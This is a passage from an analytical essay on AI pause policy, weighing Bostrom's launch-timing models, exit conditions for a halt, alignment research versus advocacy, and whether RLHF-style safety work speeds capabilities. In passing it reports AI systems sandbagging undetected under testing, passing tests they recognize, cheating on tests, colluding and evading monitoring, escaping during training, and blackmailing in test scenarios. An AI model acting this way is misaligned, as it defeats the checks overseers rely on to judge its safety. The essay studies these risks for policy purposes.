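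But consent matters for a halt too. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should favor launching sooner. A halt would impose a burden on them that they may never have agreed to. A majority vote could settle the matter fairly, and the polls suggest that most Americans would vote to wait, but a vote wouldn't remove that burden.

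Bostrom's first model counts only existing people, and a footnote says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. One critic compares two launches that the model therefore treats the same. One has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The other is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second launch monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. The critic concludes that the first launch must be at least as monstrous. The same reasoning applies at lower risks. At 19%, the second kind of launch would kill about one and a half billion people.

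In his replies, Bostrom said that the first model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include some of the factors it omits, but he denies that even those imply a policy. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. And a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still produces extremely unequal results, which many people care about.

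These replies answer only part of the objection. The difference between killing and allowing may help a government deciding whether to impose a halt, but it helps a company much less, because the company would be doing the launching. Inequality is a further reason to reject the second launch, but it doesn't make the first one better. The first is worse because nobody is left.

Bostrom said that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people. He treats that view as one part of a more complicated position and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies, as his earlier papers did for future generations. He added, correctly, that governments spend much more on present citizens than on people who might exist in thousands of years. But this doesn't show that governments are indifferent to extinction. They plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and a voter who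 cares less about distant descendants than about her own children can still care a great deal that those descendants exist.

Other critics said that the paper presents a choice between superintelligence and death, when ordinary medicine might also lengthen lives. Some suggested cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either medicine or cryonics would lengthen the best timeline, but he noted that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that research on aging has been slow.

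### How a halt could end

A pause with a set end date is the simplest kind to negotiate, and governments can plan around it, but it is also the kind most likely to end before alignment is solved. In the breakthrough example, a 21-year pause would end before the breakthrough about a third of the time. A halt that ends when some condition is met avoids this, but someone has to define the condition and judge whether it has been met.

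One possible condition for ending a halt is agreement among experts, and both the October 2025 statement and Colbourn proposed a version of it. A rule requiring near-unanimity, like Colbourn's, would let a small minority prolong the halt indefinitely. Yampolskiy, for example, might never agree. A simple majority would be easier to reach, but most researchers in AI Impacts' surveys already put the risk well below 50%, so depending on the threshold, a majority rule might never start a halt.

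Bostrom thinks a law that permits superintelligence once it meets certain safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that it could be hard to state sensible standards precisely enough. He also models how much tests could help. In his model, researchers test the system each time they have cut its risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing equals its risk at that point, so a system with an 80% risk fails four tests out of five.

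Such tests are good at catching terrible systems but bad at distinguishing a fairly safe one from a fairly dangerous one. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. Passing ten tests in a row is only about three times as likely at 10% risk as at 20%. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the pause by about two years and raises the risk slightly. In both, people do better than with a fixed launch date, because they can launch sooner when results are good and wait when they aren't.

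This assumes that the system doesn't try to pass. When testers pushed Astra to underperform, it could already do so undetected. A superintelligence that recognized a test might pass every time whatever its real risk, so even a thousand passes wouldn't show that it was safe. An exit condition would therefore need evidence beyond behavior, such as a theory that explains why the system would behave the same way without supervision. Researchers don't yet have such a theory.

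Governments could also end a halt in stages. They could raise the limit on training compute a little, study the systems that developers build under the new limit, and lower it again if those systems behave badly. Each step would then be a small version of Bostrom's late pause, with real systems to examine. But the last step would still lead to a system more capable than any they had tested, and governments would have to be willing to lower the limit again after companies had built businesses on the newer systems.

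The opposite danger is a halt that never ends. Bostrom thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere. He describes how it could happen even if nobody wanted a permanent ban. Governments might postpone the end of the halt each time the date arrived. Or the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, until a new generation took over and felt the same. In the simple timing model, the halt does end, because the risk keeps falling toward a fixed level at which launching is best. Real governments, however, could keep lowering the level of risk they were willing to accept.

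Ending a halt too early is still the worse mistake for someone with a very high estimate, even if only existing people count. With a 95% risk and 10% progress a year, the best time to launch is after 15.5 years. Launching ten years earlier would cut the average person's life expectancy by about 27%, and launching ten years later would cut it by about 10%. Counting future generations widens the gap, because people could still end a halt that had gone on too long but could not reverse extinction.

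## Is alignment research needed even if development halts?

People asked to choose between a halt and alignment research often reject the choice, saying that each needs the other. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, defends a version of this answer in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. He supports serious effort toward restraint but thinks it would be a mistake to give up alignment research for it. Even if he is right, one of the two may already have enough people working on it, so a researcher or donor still has to decide where to put the next year or the next million dollars.

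### What research adds to a halt

The most familiar argument for continuing alignment research is that a halt ends safely only if someone has solved the alignment problem in the meantime. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* criticizes campaigners for imagining that a halt will necessarily make developers more careful, and supporters of research can agree with that. But the argument is about work done during the halt, and if a halt lasted thirty years, researchers could do most of that work after it began. Someone who cared about both a halt and alignment research could campaign now and return to research once a treaty was in force. That plan fails if the halt turns out to be short, or if so many people leave the field that it takes years to rebuild.

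Some supporters of a halt don't want to spend the time on alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares would first make people smarter. Carlsmith replies that the smarter people would probably still have to do alignment research on real AI systems, so the plan only postpones it. He also expects any method that improves living brains to take more than a decade. Running detailed copies of human brains on computers might be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on that directly. He expects safe AI systems that do alignment research to come sooner, even if AI helps with both.

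Research is also insurance in case no halt happens or a halt fails. Under the survival formula, a research program that raises the chance of survival without a halt by 10 percentage points adds 9.5 points to overall survival when a halt has a 5% chance, and 5 points when a halt has a 50% chance. The same gain in the chance of survival after a halt adds only 0.5 points when a halt has a 5% chance, and 5 points when it has a 50% chance.

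| Chance of a sufficient halt | Overall value of 10 more points of survival after a halt | Overall value of 10 more points of survival without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 9.5 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 1 point |

A pessimist will object that research wouldn't add 10 points without a halt. Suppose the program would add 10 points after a halt but only one point without it. If a halt has a 5% chance, the program adds about 1.45 points on average, and nearly two-thirds of that comes from the case where no halt happens. If a halt has a 50% chance, the program adds 5.5 points, and less than a tenth comes from that case. So people who expect no halt should value research mainly for what it can do without one, even if that is very little.

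Alignment research can make a halt more or less valuable, which weakens the claim that each course needs the other. For the pessimist who gave a 60% chance of survival after a halt and 3% without one, each percentage point added to the probability of a halt raised the chance of survival by 0.57 points. If research made a halt end more safely, raising the 60% to 70%, each point would be worth 0.67. But if research improved the odds without a halt, raising the 3% to 13%, each point would be worth only 0.47, because the research would partly substitute for a halt.

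A third argument is that research produces the evidence that could persuade governments to halt. In two 2022 forum posts, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged alignment researchers to work on "buying time", and much of what they suggested was technical research. The second post, *Ways to buy time*, recommended demonstrating deception or power seeking in existing models and finding flaws in the alignment methods that companies planned to rely on. They hoped that a test would reveal misaligned behavior just before a company released a dangerous model, and that the company would then slow down and warn other companies. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was similar, though it was prompted by an agent's escape during training rather than a planned test.

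Carlsmith also mentions in a footnote that technical work can help make the case for restraint, but only some alignment research does this. A theorem about idealized agents is unlikely to persuade a minister, and a technique that fixes a visible failure may reassure ministers instead. Even good evidence may not be enough, since governments had a detailed report on the Hugging Face attack and still hadn't capped training by December.

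The last argument is that alignment research supplies the tests for deciding when to resume development. Carlsmith would require a safety case, a detailed argument that a system is safe, at least as thorough as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. A company could not legally take the next step until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear standards. Without alignment research, nobody would know what a safety case should contain or how to check it.

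Within one country, regulators could read a company's safety case without passing its secrets to competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder between the United States and China. To judge an American safety case, an international body might need to see how the model works, and American officials would assume that any Chinese staff would pass it on. Any secret project in China could then use the leaked methods, which would shorten how long a halt could safely last. He mentions AI-assisted checking and more neutral reviewers as possible remedies but doesn't claim that either would work. Better tests would help most if reviewers could run them without learning how to build the model, so developing such tests is a useful research goal.

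### Whether research needs stronger models

All four arguments assume that alignment research can make progress during a halt. In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, one opponent denied this, arguing that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and so need to build, observe and correct. A pause would confine researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the opponent thought developers could already align pretty well. The opponent acknowledged that people could still trick GPT-4 into breaking its rules, but said people can trick well-meaning humans too.

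The opponent's best evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. MIRI later said its research from those years had largely failed. The opponent thinks a pause would bring back those conditions, and researchers would come to accept plausible but false ideas because no experiment could refute them.

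But a halt that began now would leave researchers with far better material than they had in 2019, or even in 2023. Existing models cheat on tests, cooperate in secret and can sometimes evade monitoring, which earlier researchers could only imagine. No user tricked the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they aren't comparable to a well-meaning human who gets fooled. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave existing models in use and permit limited further training, which is enough for many experiments.

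Much about these models is also unexplained, including why they make particular choices. Research on even small models can be useful. Chen and colleagues' agents used them to develop training methods that also improved larger models. Those methods only partly corrected sycophancy, so even well-studied failures are far from fixed.

In a more careful version of the opponent's claim, Bostrom expects safety progress to jump once researchers have the actual system that could become a superintelligence. Larsen and colleagues, who are much more pessimistic about alignment, also think later research is worth more. They guessed that a year of research with powerful AI assistants might be worth five to ten times as much as a year in 2022. Both claims support stopping late, but only for someone who can be confident of stopping in time.

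Building models slightly stronger than today's also doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how a system would behave once it no longer needed human approval, because those models would still need it. Each new generation gives researchers new failures to study but leaves them less time to do so.

The objection that alignment research would suffer without stronger models is more serious for a long halt than a short one. Existing models probably have enough unexplained behavior to occupy the field for several years. In a thirty-year halt, however, experiments on a fixed set of models might stop teaching researchers much long before the end. Governments could then let a supervised laboratory train a slightly stronger model for safety research, but this would make the halt harder to police.

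### Building the brakes

Carlsmith's essay is about this middle ground between racing and a long ban. He distinguishes progress in safety from restraint in developing capabilities, and argues that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do most of the work. In his view, someone who admits that humanity might need to slow down to survive, but rules out ever doing so, is in effect saying that if it does need to, "our plan is to die". He therefore most wants companies and governments to build "the brakes", the ability to restrain development if stronger evidence shows that they must.

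The option to halt later is most valuable to people who are unsure how hard alignment is. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90% without a halt and 30% with one if alignment is hard, and 5% either way if it is easy. Suppose too that a halt has side effects as bad as 10 percentage points of risk. For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard, the total expected harm is 30.5 points if nobody ever halts, 22.5 if governments halt regardless, and 15.5 if governments can find out which case is true and halt only if alignment is hard. For someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that alignment is hard, waiting for the evidence reduces the expected harm by only half a point compared with halting at once, and the evidence might come too late. People with very high estimates therefore have good reason to want governments to be able to halt development, but little reason to want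 them to wait before doing so.

Carlsmith thinks that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for at least a few years. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so he puts a person's yearly risk of death at 0.75%, where Bostrom uses 2.5%. He puts the yearly risk of a non-AI catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects at about 0.1%. On those figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks each added year could easily do that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His 0.75% is the better figure for a short delay. Over several decades, the people alive today would age and their death rate would climb, so Bostrom's figure becomes more realistic.

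He doesn't think politics makes restraint hopeless. Like Grace, he thinks two countries might race only because each expects the other to. Political will may change quickly as AI starts to affect people's lives. He borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. He is more hopeful about governments regulating their own companies than about rival countries cooperating, but fairly pessimistic about both.

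One of his main reservations about international restraint is that AI methods would keep improving. At roughly the rate of progress Scher and colleagues assume, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years. A pause would probably slow that progress, but stopping it entirely would take surveillance he finds frightening. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could probably hold for a few years, but doubts it could last for decades.

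He also fears that a successful regime could concentrate enormous power. If no neutral body can approve new systems, countries might merge their AI projects, or one country might use military dominance to stop everyone else. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states through restraint, and he complains that people in AI safety often refuse to admit that this is a real drawback. A clumsy attempt at restraint might cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. For these reasons, he accepts that stopping could at some point become the wrong choice even while a significant risk of misalignment remains.

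These doubts lead him to favor continuing alignment research. If a halt will probably last only a few years, someone has to use those years well, and he wants any agreement to allow alignment research on real systems, including enough computing power for AI systems to do much of it. He also expects restraint to work in stages, with new safety standards at each level of capability, so researchers would not finish at any single point. But he concedes that concentrating on a ban makes more sense for someone highly confident that only a ban lasting several decades would save humanity. That is close to MIRI's position, and he thinks nobody should be so confident.

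### Buying time first

In their first 2022 post, Larsen and colleagues accepted much of MIRI's pessimism but drew a different conclusion. They thought AGI was 5 to 15 years away and that existing approaches to alignment would probably fail. They still wanted the best researchers to stay where they were, but thought 40–60% of the field should work on buying time, up from about 20% then. This work included persuading people at AI companies, setting safety standards and designing tests for dangerous behavior. They acknowledged that they had little experience with governments.

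Their main argument is that a delay gives every alignment researcher more time. If 300 people work on alignment (a rough guess from that time) and AGI is ten years away, an average researcher who continues contributes ten years of work. If she instead delays AGI by 12 days, the other researchers gain about ten years of work between them. However, if 30,000 people were improving AI (another rough guess), delaying all of them by 12 days would mean holding up about 1,000 years of work. Persuading them one at a time would be hopeless, but a law or an agreement between companies can hold up thousands at once.

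The same multiplication limits how many people should switch, because extra time is worth less when fewer people are left to use it. Suppose alignment progress is the number of researchers times the years they have, and everyone is equally productive. If each person who switches delays AGI by 12 days, switching doesn't increase progress. If each adds 24 days, a quarter of the field should switch, and if each adds two months, 40% should. The best share never exceeds half, however much time each person adds, because beyond that point the loss of researchers outweighs the extra time. Recommending a share as high as 60% therefore requires assuming that the people who leave are less productive than those who stay.

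The calculation also assumes that research achieves something. If Yudkowsky is right that people can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, extra time for the same researchers would help very little. Giving researchers more time therefore makes sense for people who think alignment is very hard but that good researchers are making progress.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the post appeared, thought the world would be much worse if many people followed the post's advice, although buying time was among the things he most wanted to do himself. He worried that a community devoted to persuasion would start to exaggerate and lose the ability to think clearly. Telling people how powerful AGI will be can also make them want to build it. He said that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped them build AGI faster. Another commenter pointed out that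 good research ideas take time to spread, so early work can be worth more than the same work done later.

Since 2022, the case for buying time has shifted its focus from AI companies toward governments and the public. *The bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that an extra unit of effort does more good in advocacy than in research, and notes that industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. The paper compares advocacy mainly with research on AI governance, so it shows less about alignment research. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on superintelligence and extinction risk. Supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment for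 a lawmaker than voting for a halt, but the campaign won more support than many people in the field expected.

In her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace complained that people in AI safety apply a double standard. When alignment looks extremely hard, they are eager to put enormous effort into it, but they treat similar difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to give up. Campaigners for a halt can apply the opposite double standard. Someone who thinks a 2% chance of a treaty is worth a lifetime's work can't dismiss alignment research merely because it has a 2% chance of success.

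### Who could move, and at what cost

Campaigning doesn't always take people away from research. *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) describes a field with many papers and very little clear communication with the public. ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails, and it can hire people who have never trained a model to do both. However, the money donors spend on lobbyists and journalists could have paid for research.

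Some policy work does need technical skill, such as working out how inspectors could check what a data center is doing. Larsen and colleagues thought buying time best suited people who were good at running experiments, strengthening other people's ideas and explaining them. They thought alignment research needed people who could work with little guidance and tolerate long periods of confusion. One reader objected that the first group's skills are those of a good experimental researcher, and that the field needs such researchers to test the second group's ideas. The reader also thought nearly half the field was already buying time under such a broad definition, since safety staff at AI companies can persuade their employers not to release a dangerous model. Staff who left to campaign would lose that influence and their access to unreleased systems.

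How much research the field would lose depends most on how unevenly talent is spread. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. Suppose 10 of the 300 researchers are each worth 50 of the others. If 145 of the other 290 moved to policy, the field would lose nearly half its people but only 18% of its research. If AGI were otherwise ten years away, those 145 would have to delay it by about 2.2 years to make up for the lost research. If everyone were equally productive, they would have to delay it by more than nine years.

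Larsen and colleagues would move people out of alignment research if they had tried for years without a promising idea, or had good reason to think they were worse at it than others. They thought it was fairly easy to identify the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell which of those would become exceptional. In the example, moving one of the ten by mistake would lose as much research as moving 50 of the others, so anyone who might be one of the ten should probably stay.

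## Does alignment research bring dangerous AI closer?

The advice that a gifted researcher should stay in alignment assumes that her work doesn't also help companies build dangerous systems sooner. Some supporters of a halt think it does, in four ways. Safety work can make a product usable, and revenue from that product then funds larger models. Its methods can make models more capable, because a technique meant to make a model truthful may mostly make its answers more accurate. It can reassure customers and regulators who would otherwise have insisted on caution. It can also bring talented people into AI companies, where they help build stronger models.

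OpenAI's early history gives some support to the worry about talent. Amodei, who started a safety team there before he co-founded Anthropic, has said that the whole reason OpenAI scaled up its language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for an alignment method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is also the main example for the other three routes.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

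RLHF trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers start with a model that has only learned to predict text, so it might continue a question with more questions. They usually first train it to imitate good answers that people have written. Then the model writes several answers to the same question and people rank them. The next stage needs far more ratings than people could supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the main model writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

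Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. A team there had applied it to language models by 2019, and in late 2022 OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He never expected RLHF to be enough, because people have trouble judging the consequences of what an AI does, and a system could behave well until it was too late to correct it. But more ambitious methods, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, use the same basic techniques, so he thought researchers should get the simple version working first. Otherwise they could only speculate about how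 it would fail.

He thought the speed-up was small for several reasons. Companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. People who work on safety are also a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. In a footnote he guessed that he had been among the 100 people who accelerated AI most in those years, though not among the top ten, and that he had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by "a few days".

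Christiano also doubted that withholding useful methods was a sensible way to slow AI. He compared it to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters turn against them. He argued that if AI stayed clumsy for longer, people would underestimate it and then catch up abruptly. He would rather have the first transformative training runs cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because companies already spending heavily have less room to scale up suddenly.

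In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic estimated that ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, largely because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that a free, convenient chat window had contributed more than RLHF, and that the public would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

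Christiano and his critic disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano was willing to accept a figure of $10 billion in new investment if that meant 2–5% of all AI investment that year. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because much of the new money would go directly toward AGI.

Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this. In 2022 OpenAI trained one model to imitate answers that people rated highly, and later trained a similar one with RLHF against a reward model. Christiano saw real but modest differences, though another commenter found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue than the imitation-trained model. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without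 RLHF. But Sydney also repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it poorly in general.

The most plausible reading came from a commenter who thought RLHF improves good answers only a little but does much more to prevent bad ones. Companies care a lot about bad answers when deciding whether to release a product, so on this reading RLHF could matter commercially even if it hardly changed what models could do.

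### The break-even point

Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, developing it for safety achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that any harm still has to be weighed against the benefits.

The weighing is simple in principle. Suppose a piece of research adds g percentage points to the chance of survival but brings dangerous AI forward by d years, and each year of extra time is worth v points. Then

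net gain = g − d × v

If g is 1 and v is 4, the research breaks even when it brings the danger forward by three months. The table uses the same v for the guesses about RLHF. Each value in the last column is also the smallest gain in survival that would make up for the speed-up.

| What sped AI up | Who guessed | Speed-up | Survival lost if a year is worth 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | Christiano | A few days (4 used here) | 0.04 points |
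| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 0.1–0.3 points |
| The release of ChatGPT | His critic | 8–16 weeks | 0.6–1.2 points |

If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, the critic's range implies that the resulting speedup lowered the chance of survival by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Even on the critic's numbers, RLHF was worthwhile if its benefits to alignment raised that chance by about two-thirds of a point. Christiano thinks it brought the field a step closer to methods that will work. Someone who thinks that training on human judgment can never align a superintelligence would put the benefit near zero, so bringing dangerous AI even a few days closer would not be worthwhile. Christiano accepts that this view, if true, would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF".

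The hardest quantity to estimate is d. It should measure how much sooner the dangerous system arrives, which can be much less than how much sooner a particular product arrives. If ChatGPT brought forward investment that GPT-4 would have attracted a few months later, most of that lead disappears before the dangerous system arrives. Christiano expected effects like this to cancel most of the benefit of avoiding RLHF to slow AI development.

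### Do high estimates make the speed-up worse?

Someone who puts the risk at 95% seems to have more reason to worry about lost time than someone who puts it at 20%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year of it lowers the risk by 9.5 percentage points on the first estimate and 2 points on the second. Research that lowers the risk by one point would therefore break even if it brought dangerous AI closer by about five and a half weeks on the first estimate, or six months on the second.

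But the comparison gives both people the same one-point gain. A technique that removes 1% of the remaining risk is worth 0.95 points to the first person and 0.2 to the second, so both break even at about five weeks. The catastrophe estimate cancels out because it multiplies the value of the research and the value of the time equally. The break-even point depends on how much of the risk the technique removes compared with how much an extra year would remove.

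People with very high estimates usually also think that progress is slow, and this works the other way. If safety work removes only 1% of a 95% risk each year, a year is worth 0.95 points, and a one-point gain can justify a speed-up of more than twelve months. If a person expects nothing useful to happen in the extra time, v is zero and no speed-up matters, at least for the chance of survival. (Everyone would still lose some months of life, which the formula leaves out.)

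Hardly anyone who campaigns for a halt can set v at zero, though, because extra time also gives governments a chance to act. For the pessimist who gave a 3% chance of survival without a halt, each percentage point added to the chance of a halt raised the chance of survival by 0.57 points. If another year made a halt two points more likely, that year would be worth about 1.1 points of survival even if all alignment research were useless. She probably also thinks most research gains very little. If g is 0.1, she should reject any project that brings the danger forward by more than about a month.

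A very high estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe strengthens the objection that alignment research speeds up dangerous AI, but only for people who have some hope that extra time would help and little hope for the research. MIRI holds roughly this view. Someone who thinks alignment researchers are making good progress would also value extra time highly, but would expect more from each research project.

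### Which research helps capabilities most

A researcher choosing a project can't wait years to find out what d was. One clue is whether more capable models already do better on whatever she hopes to improve. If they do, larger models may fix the problem without her work, and a method that fixes it faster may do so just by making models more capable.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and found the combination of scores that differed most among 26 chat models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety. For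 comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

Around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The table shows some of the results, and its last column gives a judgment of how work in each area would most likely speed up AI.

| Research area | Correlation with capability, from Ren and colleagues | Likeliest way to speed up AI |
|---|---|---|
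| Training on human preferences, including RLHF | 62% to 79% | Makes products more useful |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't fully judge) | 78% to 89% | Helps models get hard questions right |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | Improves general accuracy |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's rules) | −43% to −28% | Removes an obstacle to selling the product |
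| Reducing sycophancy | −67% | Makes products more trustworthy |
| Suppressing knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% | Reassures regulators |
| Studying how models work inside | Not tested | May suggest better designs |
| Demonstrating misbehavior | Not tested | May require building more capable agents |

Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They thought it happened because people tend to assume that anything from a safety team is safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. In their example, Google DeepMind reported results on a question-answering part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's designers had meant that part only as a comparison.

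The models in that study are now old, but later work both supports and complicates its main finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it refuses harmless ones, were exceptions. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. Companies still often publish only one bias score with a new model, and Desai and colleagues found that this score tracks reasoning better than it tracks bias.

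Tests of what models choose to do tell a different story. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities, and its safety scores had a correlation of only about 0.10 with LMArena, a ranking built from users' votes on chatbots. (Ren and colleagues had used an earlier version of the same ranking as an alignment benchmark, which shows how loosely people use these labels.)

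*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is a small exploratory study that tested models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. One model did so in 85% of its decisions and another in 1%. Among the first 21 models, those with higher knowledge scores behaved somewhat worse, but this pattern was much weaker when the sample grew to 40. Among models with similar knowledge scores, safety differed by developer. That could mean developers' choices affect safety, although Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown the cause.

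*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of failures in AI agents, adds that safety training reduced vulnerability much more than greater capability alone would predict. This favors alignment research, because it means companies won't solve some problems just by building larger models. A researcher who works on those problems probably has a higher g.

This doesn't show that she has a low d, because none of these correlations measure how much a safety technique speeds up AI, and they may miss the commercial route entirely. Resistance to jailbreaks doesn't make a model smarter, but a bank may refuse to buy a chatbot without it. On the other hand, work on scalable oversight could be worth doing even if it speeds up AI a lot, if people need it to supervise a superintelligence. Ren and colleagues themselves say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

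Demonstrations of misbehavior are probably the best choice for someone worried about d, since a frightening result can also slow AI down. Christiano listed them among the work that excited him most, but a critic warned that getting a model to show the warning signs of a future lethal system might require giving it some of that system's abilities. Researchers can reduce that danger by using small models. The risk from agents used to automate alignment research is harder to limit, because a company can also assign them capability research.

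### Would failing early be better?

A more radical objection would apply even to research that speeds nothing up. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but she will fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse. (Cappelen and Hawthorne also worked on the survival stories.) They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises:

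1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They count any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If the premises are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is wrong. They don't extend the argument to ordinary safety measures, since sterilizing a scalpel doesn't make later scalpels more dangerous.

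Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices, and that near-perfect control gets increasingly hard while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same pace, one bad stretch would be enough to cause a catastrophe. These are reasons to doubt that safety will last forever, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of catastrophe is 90%, the remaining 10% may depend on the measures that the argument would have us withhold.

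Others reject the second premise and want to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures can spread failures out in time, which is bad if damage grows faster and faster with power. Suppose damage equals the square of a system's power. A certain failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage, while an even chance of failure at power 2 or power 8 does 34 on average. But the argument works only if damage can keep growing. If damage stops at 30 units because everyone is dead, the average in the second case falls to 17, which is better than 25. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a maximum level of damage would limit their argument, though they think an AI could do worse things than kill everyone.

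The main weakness of the third premise is that it compares only the first failures. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but the villagers still survive. They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will come regardless, and that a disaster in the village might help protect the town. They add that AI that seems safe attracts more money and so arrives sooner, which brings back the speed-up objection.

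Their reply makes the argument depend on politics. A climber who falls from four feet stops climbing, at least for the day, but the AI industry may carry on after a serious accident, and then people suffer both the early failure and the later one. Withholding safety work helps only if the accident leads to a halt, or at least to much greater caution.

The rough odds given earlier put the chance of a sufficient halt at 1.5% without a visible disaster and 15% after one that kills many people. On the pessimist's estimates, that 13.5-point difference raises the chance of survival by 7.7 points. A safety measure that made such a disaster ten points less likely, but did nothing about later, stronger systems, would therefore lower the chance of survival by about 0.8 points on the pessimist's estimates and about 0.2 on the optimist's. Neither figure includes the people the measure would save.

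A safety measure that also worked on stronger systems could easily add more than 0.8 points, so the pessimist still has reason to support research on such measures. She has less reason to support quick fixes that hide a problem until models are much more capable. Testing can provide warnings by revealing the same failures before anyone dies, although warnings without victims have so far prompted much less government action.

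## Would near-certain catastrophe justify enforcing a halt by force?

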